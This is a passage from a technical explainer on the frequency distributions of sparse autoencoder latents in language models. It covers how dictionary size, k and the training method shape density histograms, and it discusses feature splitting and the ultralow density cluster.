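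Newer work provides less direct evidence. McDougall and colleagues computed latent frequencies for *Gemma Scope 2* over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 51 million tokens. They plot the distributions by model size and depth, and most latents are rare in all of them. They don't plot the distributions by width, though their collection would suit that comparison because it includes dictionaries of 16k to a million latents with matching L0 targets.

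*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) studies sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent fires on new text similar to text known to activate it. In the first Gemma Scope collection, wider dictionaries had lower average sensitivity. Latent frequencies also differ between widths, so the decline could have been a side effect of frequency. But sensitivity still declined with width after the researchers weighted the latents to make the frequency distributions comparable. Any comparison of latents from dictionaries of different sizes needs a similar check if the property being compared might depend on density.

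### An exception that comes from k

One published histogram seems to contradict the pattern. According to its caption, the largest of three dictionaries has a higher mean density than the smaller ones. The histogram appears in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), for which O'Neill, Wu and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on embeddings of the abstracts of about 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers. Each abstract is represented by a single vector, so a latent's density is the fraction of abstracts on which it fires.

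The three dictionaries differ in $k$ as well as size. The table compares the logarithm of the mean density, which depends only on $k$ and $n$, with the mean log density that O'Neill and colleagues measured for each set of papers.

| Latents | $k$ | $\log_{10}(k/n)$ | Mean log density, astrophysics | Mean log density, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 16 | −2.28 | −2.72 | −2.73 |
| 6,144 | 32 | −2.28 | −2.78 | −2.67 |
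| 9,216 | 64 | −2.16 | −2.47 | −2.35 |

From the smallest dictionary to the largest, $n$ triples but $k$ quadruples, so the mean density, $k/n$, must rise by a third. With $k$ fixed, the same increase in $n$ lowers the mean log density. At $k = 16$, it falls from −2.72 to −3.42 for astrophysics and from −2.73 to −3.48 for machine learning. The increase in $k$ therefore explains the exception, which is consistent with the constraint.

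The rise in $k/n$ explains only part of the change. It raises the logarithm of the mean by 0.12, while the mean log density rises by 0.25 for astrophysics and 0.38 for machine learning. The rest comes from a narrower distribution. Under the Gaussian assumption, the machine-learning figures imply that $s$ falls from 0.62 to 0.41, which brings the peak closer to the mean. O'Neill and colleagues also describe the peak becoming sharper and moving to the right as $k$ increases.

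Their full results also let us test whether the distribution keeps its shape as the dictionary grows. If it did, a fourfold increase in $n$ would lower the mean log density by 0.60 at every $k$. The next table gives the machine-learning results, with changes calculated before rounding.

| $k$ | 3,072 latents | 6,144 latents | 12,288 latents | Change from 3,072 to 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −2.73 | −3.23 | −3.64 | −0.91 |
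| 32 | −2.30 | −2.67 | −3.06 | −0.76 |
| 64 | −1.89 | −2.19 | −2.48 | −0.60 |
| 128 | −1.53 | −1.81 | −2.09 | −0.55 |

The mean log density falls with dictionary size in every row, but only the row for $k = 64$ matches a pure shift. At $k = 16$, it falls about 1.5 times as much as a pure shift would require, because the distribution also widens, with an implied $s$ of 0.62 in the smallest dictionary and 0.81 in the largest. At $k = 128$, the distribution narrows slightly. These autoencoders are small, and each input represents an abstract instead of a token, so the exact numbers may not carry over to language-model activations. Still, the results show that a fourfold increase in dictionary size can lower the mean log density by clearly more than the baseline of 0.60.

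Two dictionary sizes are out of line in the astrophysics results. For $k = 16$, the mean log density is −3.20 with 6,144 latents and −3.42 with 9,216, but −4.80 with 4,608 and −6.27 with 12,288. The last two sizes are also out of line at $k = 32$ and $k = 64$. A latent that fires on one of 272,000 abstracts has a log density of −5.43, so a mean of −6.27 is possible only if some latents never fired and received a very low placeholder value, like the $\varepsilon$ of the previous section. Yet O'Neill and colleagues report that no latents were dead at the end of training. Whatever the cause, a few latents that never fire can move a mean of logarithms a long way when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, while the median and the position of the peak are much less sensitive to them.

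### Different shapes at the same L0

The training method can change the shape even when neither L0 nor the dictionary size changes. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, compared an ordinary TopK autoencoder with two other designs on GPT-2 small, all with an L0 of 32:

- A gradient-aware autoencoder, the paper's own design, selects latents not only by their activations but also by how strongly each is likely to affect the language model's prediction loss. It estimates this effect from the gradient of the loss, and so favours latents that matter for the model's output.
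- An end-to-end autoencoder learns to preserve the language model's output, where the other two learn to reconstruct the activation vector.

In a sample of latents from each autoencoder, the median density was 0.24% for the gradient-aware one, 0.43% for TopK and 1.10% for the end-to-end one. Taken at face value, these medians mean that the typical latent fires more than four times as often in the end-to-end autoencoder as in the gradient-aware one, at the same L0.

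These medians are comparable only if the dictionaries have the same size, which Olmo and colleagues don't state for this comparison. Elsewhere in the paper, they use 15,360 latents. The sum constraint provides a way to check whether that size fits. At least half of all latents have a density equal to or above the median $m$, so the densities sum to at least $nm/2$. Since the sum is L0,

$$m\le\frac{2L_0}{n}.$$

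For 15,360 latents and an L0 of 32, the median density can't exceed 0.42%. The gradient-aware figure is within this limit, the TopK figure is slightly above it, and the end-to-end figure is far above it.

The sample may have excluded dead latents, which would raise the limit on the median. At an L0 of 32, Olmo and colleagues report that 43% of TopK latents and 29% of end-to-end latents are dead, where a latent counts as dead after only five batches without firing. If these shares apply here, the median over live latents could be as high as 0.73% for TopK and 0.59% for the end-to-end autoencoder. The TopK median would then be possible, but the end-to-end median of 1.10% would still be impossible. It would require at most about 5,800 live latents, and a dictionary of 15,360 would have about 10,900. Either the end-to-end dictionary was smaller or the sample over-represented frequent latents.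 The ratio between the medians therefore does not reliably measure the effect of the training method.

Another of their observations is better evidence that the distribution changes shape. Compared with the other autoencoders, the gradient-aware one tends to have fewer latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens, but more that fire on over 10%. If its distribution were only shifted left, both groups would be smaller. Its firings are more concentrated, which can lower the median because of the sum constraint. For example, if 20 latents each fire on 40% of tokens, they account for 8 of the 32 firings per token, leaving a quarter fewer for all the others.

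The reverse happens when training suppresses dense latents, as the frequency penalty of McDougall and colleagues does for densities above 10%. Their main sparsity penalty still pulls L0 towards its target, so the other latents fire more often to compensate. If dense latents would otherwise have produced 5 of 50 firings per token, the remaining latents now produce 50 instead of 45. Their mean density rises by 11%, which is only 0.05 on the logarithmic axis, so the peak would hardly move.

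*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) reports another change in the distribution's shape. It uses hierarchical training, in which one autoencoder learns to reconstruct its input with only the strongest latent, with the two strongest, and so on up to $k$. With $k = 128$, the frequency distribution is skewed towards lower values than under standard training, and more latents have high activation values. The paper suggests that the training encourages latents to be useful as the single strongest one on a token. If both dictionaries have the same size, their mean densities are equal, so higher densities elsewhere must offset the lower densities of many latents. Either a few latents fire much more often or fewer are silent.

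## Why larger dictionaries learn rarer features

When a dictionary grows at a fixed L0, its mean density must fall, whatever the additional latents respond to. They may capture rarer features that the smaller dictionary missed or split features it already had into narrower ones, and either change moves the density histogram to the left.

### A budget of latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a budgeting problem. A dictionary has $n$ latents to distribute among features. Feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and receives $m_i$ latents. The model assumes that each latent responds to only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of activation space. The losses from different features then add up, so the best dictionary minimises

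$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(m_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i m_i = n,$$

where $L_i(m_i)$ is the average loss on feature $i$ when it is present and has $m_i$ latents.

In the simplest case, every feature is either absent or present with strength 1. A feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it is present. One latent reconstructs the feature perfectly, leaving only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, and a second latent does not reduce the loss further. A latent for feature $i$ therefore reduces the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, where $p_i$ is the fraction of tokens on which the feature is present. A latent for a feature present on 1% of tokens reduces the loss ten times as much as a latent for one present on 0.1%, so the best dictionary of size $n$ represents the $n$ most frequent features. A larger dictionary adds the next most frequent features, which are all rarer than those already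 represented.

Michaud and colleagues then assume that frequencies follow a power law, $p_i = C\,i^{-a}$ with $a > 1$. The rarest feature in a dictionary of size $n$ has frequency $C\,n^{-a}$, so if $a = 1.5$, doubling the dictionary lowers this minimum to 35% of its previous value. The loss that more latents could still remove comes from the features beyond rank $n$, and the sum of their frequencies is proportional to $n^{-(a-1)}$. In the model, this loss therefore falls as a power law in dictionary size, as it does in real autoencoders.

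### The histogram that follows from the budget

Michaud and colleagues don't derive a density histogram, so what follows is an inference from their model. Suppose each latent fires exactly when its feature is present, so that its density equals the feature's frequency. The number of features with a frequency of at least $p$ is the rank at which $C\,i^{-a} = p$, which is $(C/p)^{1/a}$. Writing $\ell = \log_{10} p$ and differentiating gives the number of latents per unit of the logarithmic axis:

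$$h(\ell) = \frac{\ln 10}{a}\,C^{1/a}\,10^{-\ell/a} \quad\text{for } \ell \ge \log_{10}C - a\log_{10}n, \qquad h(\ell)=0 \text{ below.}$$

The bars grow by a factor of $10^{1/a}$ per unit from right to left, then stop abruptly at the rarest feature in the dictionary. The table shows the borderline case $a = 1$ with $C = 1$, in which the $i$-th most frequent feature appears on one in every $i$ tokens.

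| Position on the axis | Latents, $n = 10{,}000$ | Latents, $n = 100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 10 | 10 |
| −2 to −1 | 90 | 90 |
| −3 to −2 | 900 | 900 |
| −4 to −3 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| −5 to −4 | 0 | 90,000 |

The larger dictionary's density histogram has all the bars of the smaller one's, plus a taller bar on the left for the new, rarer latents. L0 rises from 9.8 to 12.1 because the new latents fire in addition to the existing ones. With a fixed $k$, L0 could not rise, so the existing latents would have to fire less often.

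Measured histograms, such as the near-Gaussian ones of Gao and colleagues, don't have this sharp edge. Michaud and colleagues measured two Gemma Scope dictionaries, and their results also fit a bell curve better than a power law. They ranked the latents by density and fitted a line to density against rank on logarithmic axes, between ranks 100 and 10,000. The slope was −0.74 for the dictionary of 16,384 latents and −0.57 for the one of 32,768. A single power law would give the same slope in both, whereas a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.53 has average slopes of −0.74 and −0.59 over these ranks. The slope is shallower for the larger dictionary because the same ranks lie further out in its right tail.

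The slopes are also hard to reconcile with the model's assumptions. Michaud and colleagues take them to suggest that their $\alpha$, which equals $a - 1$, is about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope of a ranking is $-a$, so a direct reading gives $a$ between 0.57 and 0.74, which is below the minimum of 1 in their derivation.

### How often a concept must occur

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) directly tested how frequency relates to dictionary size. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically indicated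 the concept. An explanation that mentioned only mid-20th-century physicists would not have counted for Feynman.

The quantitative test covered chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. The concepts were chosen to be single words with few other common meanings and to vary widely in frequency. Each word's frequency was estimated by searching for it between spaces in text similar to the training data, which overcounts words such as "lead", which also has other meanings.

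In every dictionary, a concept was more likely than not to have its own latent once its frequency exceeded a value slightly below $1/n_{\text{live}}$, where $n_{\text{live}}$ is the number of live latents. Many latents in the two larger dictionaries were dead, leaving about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live ones in the three dictionaries. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. They expect, by extrapolation, that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

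This agrees with the budget model if $a$ is close to 1, as in Zipf's law, which Templeton and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation. With $a = 1.5$, the threshold would have fallen by a factor of about 40 between the smallest and the largest dictionary, instead of about 12. But the evidence covers only three dictionaries and only concepts that a single word can name.

The thresholds are also word frequencies, not latent densities, so they don't give the left edge of the density histogram. L0 was below 300 in all three dictionaries, so the mean density of live latents could have been up to 300 times the threshold. Many of the latents for people and countries also fire on descriptions that don't include the name, so their densities can be well above the name's frequency.

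A rare concept could lack a latent because the dictionary is too small or because the language model represents the concept poorly. The test can't fully separate these explanations, because the autoencoders' training text closely resembled Claude's own. In one case, however, the dictionary was clearly the limit, since Claude could list all the London boroughs but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. A concept without its own latent may still be recoverable from several others. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

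### Recovery when the true frequencies are known

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't fully check which ones a dictionary has missed. They can do this with artificial data, whose features are known. The standard dataset in *SynthSAEBench* combines 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with frequencies from 40% to 0.05% and a power-law exponent of 0.5. *SynthSAEBench* recommends dictionaries of 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

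*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains 35 dictionaries of this size with five designs. It assumes that they learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features and leave out the other 12,288, and supports this with a plot. The budget model also fills a dictionary with the most frequent features first.

Individual latents are less accurate than the model assumes. *SynthSAEBench* scores each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches). The best design reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained enough information to do better. Having too few latents is part of the problem, because minimising squared error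 then favours latents that mix several features.

A dictionary can reconstruct its inputs well without learning even the frequent features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial features that occur independently. Three of them explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

*SynthSAEBench* can't show what happens to extremely rare features, because its rarest feature is present in one sample in 2,000, or about 100,000 of the 200 million training samples. But it shows that a rare latent need not represent a rare feature. At an L0 of 15, two of the SAE designs produced latents that looked dead over a million samples but still fired occasionally, even though no true feature in the data is nearly that rare.

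### From a sharp edge to a bell

These results suggest several ways the sharp edge could become a bell shape. All are inferences, since none of these studies compares the predicted histogram with a measured one.

First, the cut-off is gradual. In Templeton and colleagues' data, the probability that a concept has a latent follows an S-shaped curve in log frequency, whereas the budget model has a step. Randomness in training may contribute to this gradual cut-off. *Position* (2025), which examines whether repeated training runs find the same latents, reports that consistency across runs depends on feature frequency.

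A gradual cut-off produces a left slope only if it is steep enough, because rarer features are more numerous. With $a = 1$, the number of features grows tenfold with each unit to the left, so the bars shrink only if the share of features with latents falls more than tenfold per unit.

Density also differs from frequency when a latent makes mistakes. If a feature has frequency $p$, a latent that detects it has density

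$$\rho = p \cdot \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

A latent that catches 90% of a feature's occurrences but is right only 30% of the times it fires will fire three times as often as the feature occurs. Such errors would scatter latents to both sides of the edge. For $a = 1$, the sharp-edged histogram has a standard deviation of 0.43. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.55, typically a factor of 3.5, would widen it to the 0.7 used as an example in the previous section and produce a rounded peak with a longer tail on the right. Errors this large seem possible for latents that respond to loosely related text, but not for ones as precise as the Arabic-script latent.

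Features also differ in strength. The squared error from leaving out a feature grows with the square of its strength, so a feature three times as strong can be nine times as rare and still be worth a latent. Differences in strength blur the edge in density, but by themselves they would leave a sharp edge in a histogram of importance (average squared activation). Gao and colleagues' histogram has tails on both sides, so these differences can't be the whole explanation.

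### Splitting features that the dictionary already has

All these explanations assume that a rare latent stands for a separate feature, but feature splitting produces rare latents without any new feature. Templeton and colleagues found that one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If the eleven divide the original latent's firings without overlapping, their mean density is one eleventh of the original's, or 1.04 lower on the logarithmic axis. The two larger dictionaries also covered new topics, with a group of earthquake latents for which Templeton and colleagues found no counterpart in the smallest.

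Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an example of why training favours such latents. Suppose every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active per input. A larger one can use nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", with only one active per input. If all combinations are equally common, the larger dictionary is sparser, with each latent's density falling from 1/3 to 1/9 and L0 from 2 to 1, although it contains no additional information.

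Features that form a hierarchy can cause a similar change. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that under an L1 penalty, an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only when another is active. Every labrador is a dog, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both a latent that fires on every dog and one that fires on every labrador. It can either replace the dog latent with a latent for each breed or use absorption, in which the dog latent doesn't fire on labradors. If dogs appear on 1% of tokens and labradors on 0.2%, absorption lowers the dog latent's density to 0.8%, even though dogs are just as common. Dorrell tested about 14 million pairs of latents in a dictionary for GPT-2 small and found none that violated the pairwise condition.

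### Stitching dictionaries together

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask moved latents between dictionaries to distinguish new information from splitting. They trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They added each latent of the 1,536-latent dictionary, one at a time, to the 768-latent one and measured the reconstruction error. If a latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, the error should fall. If the smaller dictionary already represents that information, the reconstruction includes it twice and the error tends to rise.

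The result depended strongly on whether the smaller dictionary had a similar latent. Bussmann and Leask measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between decoder vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They called a latent in the larger dictionary "novel" if its similarity to every latent in the smaller one was at most 0.7, and a "reconstruction" latent otherwise.

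| Group | Latents | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure". Its closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.35, fires on words such as "suggest" and "report".

Novel latents make up 43% of the larger dictionary in this pair, while Bussmann and Leask give a general figure of about 35%. Few are likely to be accidents of training, because when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the 0.7 cut-off, so only about 6% would have counted as novel. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Nearly a third of the reconstruction latents also reduced the error, and Leask and colleagues had to lower the cut-off to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

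Adding novel latents raises L0 because they fire alongside the existing ones, while replacing old latents with more specific versions lowers it on average. These effects nearly cancel across the eight dictionaries, so L0 rises only from 35 to 44 as dictionary size grows 128-fold. Mean density therefore falls about a hundredfold, from 4.6% to 0.045%.

Bussmann and Leask also built dictionaries by collecting novel latents from successively larger ones without making the exchanges. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288. Its mean density was about three times as high, which suggests that splitting accounts for a good part of the usual fall in density.

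Many rare latents also appear to be combinations of more common ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the decoder vectors of the 49,152-latent dictionary. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Its latents resembled those from ordinary dictionaries of similar size, but they explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the larger dictionary's latents were not just combinations of them.

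### Features that absorb any number of latents

A feature such as San Francisco might stop splitting once every recognisable subtopic has a latent. A feature manifold, which takes a continuous range of values in several dimensions, such as the points of a circle, may have no such stopping point. When Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on a circle, additional latents divided it into shorter arcs and kept lowering the loss slightly. The loss levelled off only after dozens of latents.

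In their budget model, they represent this by letting the loss on each feature fall as $L(m) = m^{-\beta}$. The best allocation makes the gain from one more latent, $\beta\,p_i\,m_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, equal for all features, so $m_i$ is proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. There are two regimes:

- If $\beta > a - 1$, the gains from subdividing a feature fade quickly, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $n$.
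- If $\beta < a - 1$, that number grows only as $n^{(1+\beta)/a}$, so a shrinking share of the dictionary goes to new features. With $a = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a tenfold larger dictionary finds only five times as many features.

One manifold can be enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated the allocation with $a = 1.5$, where the most frequent feature is a manifold and every other feature needs one latent. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $a - 1$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the remaining 97 million latents all went to the manifold. This number follows from the formula for the gain. With $\beta = 0.05$, the 97-millionth latent on the manifold reduces the loss about as much as a first latent for the feature ranked 2.9 million.

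The simulation doesn't include densities, but if the 97 million latents divided the manifold without overlapping, their average density would be at most about $10^{-8}$. Most would count as dead over a window of 10 million tokens. Over a longer window, they would look like a huge number of rare features, although they all describe the most common feature.

Nobody knows $a$ or $\beta$ for a language model, so it is unclear whether real dictionaries behave this way. Michaud and colleagues found that hollow spheres in higher dimensions could absorb at least 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05 for six to eight dimensions. But when the distance from the centre also varied, as the strength of real features does, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. They think this is probably the strongest argument against the problem occurring in practice.

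Real dictionaries also show little sign of thousands of latents lying on one low-dimensional manifold, which should make their decoder vectors nearly parallel. In some Gemma Scope dictionaries, Michaud and colleagues found only 10 to 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in the dictionary they examined more closely, those neighbours were dead.

### The limit of one latent per data point

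Under an L1 penalty, splitting can continue even without a manifold. Dorrell proves that if the dictionary is wide enough, giving every data point its own latent is optimal. Suppose two latents with perpendicular decoder vectors reconstruct a data point with activations of 3 and 4. The penalty is proportional to their sum, 7. A single latent that points directly at the reconstruction produces the same result with an activation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, so the penalty is lower. With unlimited latents, the same replacement is possible wherever two latents with different directions fire together.

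For $T$ data points, each latent in this solution fires once, so its density is $1/T$. The histogram would have a single bar at this lowest measurable nonzero density, regardless of how often the underlying features occur. The L1 objective therefore does not itself stop a growing dictionary from splitting features further once it has found the right ones.

Dorrell's general argument applies once the dictionary has $T(T+1)/2$ latents for $T$ data points, or about 500 billion latents for a million points. But a much smaller dictionary can be equally good. Data points on the same ray from the decoder's offset can share a latent, and points within a distance $\lambda$ of the offset need none. An additional latent lowers the loss only if some data point has a reconstruction error above $\lambda$. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four latents were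 active, one for each arm.

A language model's activations are unlikely to lie on so few rays, so splitting could go much further there. The encoder limits it, however, because a latent that computes its activation from one dot product and a bias can't always single out one data point. TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty, but they still benefit from replacing two active latents with one, since this frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

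## Double peaks and the ultralow density cluster

Some density histograms have a second peak far to the left of the main one. The latents in this peak fire very rarely but aren't dead, and Bricken and colleagues named them the ultralow density cluster. The previous section's explanations, rarer features and finer splitting, would extend the main peak to the left, but they don't explain why a separate group should form.

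### Run A/16

Bricken and colleagues think that every latent would ideally end training either as a meaningful feature or completely dead, but many of theirs did neither. Their main example is A/16, a dictionary they trained on the 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model. Its histogram has a left peak near $10^{-7}$ and a right peak near $10^{-5}$. They call the right peak the "high density cluster", although a latent there fires on only about one token in 100,000. The right peak may itself be two peaks, one near $10^{-5}$ and one near $10^{-3}$, a possibility they were still investigating.

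Anecdotally, almost all latents in the right peak were interpretable and almost none in the left peak were. The formal interpretability scores come from a different dictionary, A/1, and leave out its rarest latents. Of the 4,096 latents in A/1, 168 never fired on 100 million tokens and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million.

Sampling error probably didn't create the left peak. If Bricken and colleagues also used 100 million tokens for A/16, a latent with a density of $10^{-7}$ fired about ten times. The typical error in its position on the logarithmic axis is then about 0.14, far less than the 2 units between the peaks.

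In many small preliminary experiments, the two groups of latents were perfectly separable by density. In wide dictionaries with a strong L1 penalty, they often overlap. This is expected if greater width and sparsity both shift the main peak left, towards the cluster. When the groups overlap, the histogram alone can't show whether a rare latent belongs to the cluster or represents a rare feature.

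### Telling the groups apart when they overlap

Bricken and colleagues could still separate the groups by also plotting each latent's encoder bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors.

The bias sets how strong a match with the encoder vector has to be before the latent fires. Suppose the strength of the match across tokens follows a Gaussian with mean zero. A threshold of 4.3 standard deviations gives a density of $10^{-5}$, and one of 5.2 gives $10^{-7}$, so raising the threshold by about a fifth makes the latent fire a hundred times less often. Real activations aren't Gaussian, but a strongly negative bias similarly restricts a latent to extreme inputs.

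The dot product measures whether a latent detects the same thing that it reconstructs. If an activation vector contains an amount $a$ of the latent's decoder vector $d_i$, this part contributes

$$e_i \cdot (a\,d_i) = a\,(e_i \cdot d_i)$$

to the latent's input, where $e_i$ is the encoder vector. When the dot product is 1, the latent registers exactly the amount that the decoder then adds back. When it is 0, the latent detects one direction and writes another.

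A comment on Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) reports that the frequent latents in the plot have dot products close to 1, while the ultralow ones have strongly negative biases and dot products spread widely and roughly symmetrically around 0. The commenter then plotted the same quantities for a dictionary Nanda had released. The dot products looked much the same, but the rare latents did not have more negative biases than the others. The dot product may therefore be a more reliable sign of a rare latent than the bias, though two dictionaries are little evidence.

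A similar split appears in newer autoencoders. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on squared weights to TopK autoencoders for the language model Pythia-70M, and the cosine similarity between encoder and decoder vectors then had two clear peaks. The same penalty lowered the similarities without splitting them in BatchTopK autoencoders, which limit the number of active latents over a whole batch instead of on each token. Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as alive if its similarity exceeds 0.1, regardless of how often it fires, so their two groups need not correspond to two density peaks.

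### Nanda's replication

Nanda trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the 2,048 neurons of another one-layer language model, using 2 billion tokens. The histogram again had two clear peaks. About 60% of latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and none were dead. The cluster was much larger than in A/1, and Nanda suspected this was because of a simpler method of resetting rare latents during training.

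Nanda's cut-off of $10^{-4}$ is a hundred times the one that Bricken and colleagues used for A/1. The same density can therefore have opposite meanings in the two studies:

| Density | In A/16 | In Nanda's dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | Left peak | Low enough to be reset during training |
| $10^{-5}$ | Right peak, mostly interpretable | Ultralow |
| $10^{-4.5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | To the right of the peak at $10^{-5}$ | Left peak, apparently uninterpretable |
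| $10^{-3}$ | Possible third peak | Normal |

A cut-off is useful only if it falls in the gap between the peaks, and the gap has to be located separately for each dictionary. Nanda's training method also affected where the left peak could lie, because it reset every latent with a density below $10^{-5}$. Nanda points out that these resets would prevent the autoencoder from learning real features that are this rare.

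The autoencoder preserved 92% of the layer's contribution to the language model's predictions with the rare latents and 91% without them. None of the rare latents that Nanda looked at seemed interpretable, whereas six of the first eight other latents did.

Nanda then found that nearly all the rare latents had almost the same encoder direction. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity to the group's average encoder vector exceeded 0.95, whereas two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The rare latents' decoder vectors pointed in many different directions.

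Latents with the same encoder direction fire on overlapping sets of tokens, since any input that activates one latent also activates every latent with a lower threshold. On one input that was extreme in the shared direction, about 9,300 of the rare latents (95%) fired at once, whereas on average fewer than one fires per token.

A second autoencoder, trained from a different random seed, also had a cluster with a shared encoder direction. The similarity between the two average directions was 0.96. Nanda tried several ways to find out what the direction stood for, mostly without success:

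- The texts with the highest values had no obvious pattern, and edits that seemed irrelevant to the meaning lowered the value.
- The direction wasn't concentrated in a few neurons, and it was unrelated to the average activation vector or to vectors of unusual length.
- Its effect on the predicted next token was spread over the vocabulary, with some preference for tokens that begin with a space.

Nanda also tried to remove the direction by keeping a new autoencoder's weights perpendicular to it at every training step. A new ultralow density cluster formed. Its encoder vectors also resembled one another, but pointed in a different direction from the first cluster's.

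Because of a bug, Nanda's code didn't hold the decoder vectors at length one, which may have affected these results. The cluster was also much smaller in a follow-up on a two-layer model, where Nanda found truly dead latents but few ultralow density ones. The follow-up used the output of the MLP instead of its neurons, so either that or the change of model could explain the difference.

### Latents that are slow to die

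The comment on Nanda's post also suggests that ultralow latents are still in the process of dying. A useless latent's weights receive a gradient only when it fires, and the L1 penalty then pushes its encoder towards firing less. As it fires less often, it gets fewer updates, so the last stage of dying takes extremely long. In the roughly 8.2 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues trained on, a latent with a density of $10^{-7}$ would fire only about 800 times.

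A simple model shows how this could produce a separate peak. Suppose that each firing lowers a latent's density by a small fraction $c$. A latent with density $\rho$ fires $\rho$ times per token on average, so over $T$ tokens

$$\frac{d\rho}{dT} = -c\,\rho^2, \qquad \rho(T) = \frac{\rho_0}{1 + c\,\rho_0\,T} \approx \frac{1}{cT} \quad\text{for large } T.$$

The starting density $\rho_0$ drops out because frequent latents decline quickly and rare ones slowly, so useless latents that start at very different densities bunch together. For a peak at $10^{-7}$ after 8.2 billion vectors, each firing must lower the density by about 0.12%. Doubling the training would move the peak 0.3 to the left on a $\log_{10}$ scale. Real latents won't all have the same constant $c$, but the model illustrates the commenter's point that the cluster's position would reflect the length of training rather than the frequency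 of anything in the text.

The hypothesis accounts for most of the observations. Bricken and colleagues found that longer training kills off more of the ultralow latents. The shared encoder direction also makes sense, because the encoder vector $w$ that keeps a latent as quiet as possible is roughly the one that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)\big],$$

its average activation for a given bias $b$. This $w$ points in a direction that leaves nearly all the data on the silent side of the threshold. Every dying latent would move towards it, whatever the random seed, and if training rules out that direction, the latents would settle on the next best one. The tokens that still activate them would have nothing else in common, which explains why nobody could interpret them. Nothing comparable would align the decoder vectors, whose updates mainly reduce the damage that a latent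 does when it fires. Nanda found this argument persuasive.

One observation from Nanda's training run contradicts it. After about 1.6 billion tokens, the rare latents began to fire more often instead of less. Their densities rose past the reset threshold of $10^{-5}$, and by 2 billion tokens most were between $10^{-4.5}$ and $10^{-4}$. The bug might be responsible, since the L1 penalty is less effective if decoder vectors can grow, but Nanda didn't test this. As a direct test, the comment suggests exempting a random subset of rare latents from resetting and checking whether they become steadily rarer.

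Other experiments support parts of the mechanism. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a toy network had 20 dimensions for 20 features, enough to give each its own. When each feature was absent 99% of the time, about 82% of them still appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. By step 1,500, the features had appeared in too few batches for the network to learn them properly. These are features of a toy network, not autoencoder latents, but the result shows that slow learning of rare features can create a pattern that more training removes.

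Jedryszek and Crook add a weight penalty that shrinks a latent's weights at every step, whether or not the latent fires. If useless latents survive only for lack of updates, this penalty should eliminate them. In one comparison, it reduced the number of alive latents from 16,384 to 1,699. It may also have removed useful latents, so the result supports this explanation only indirectly.

### A real direction or a training artefact

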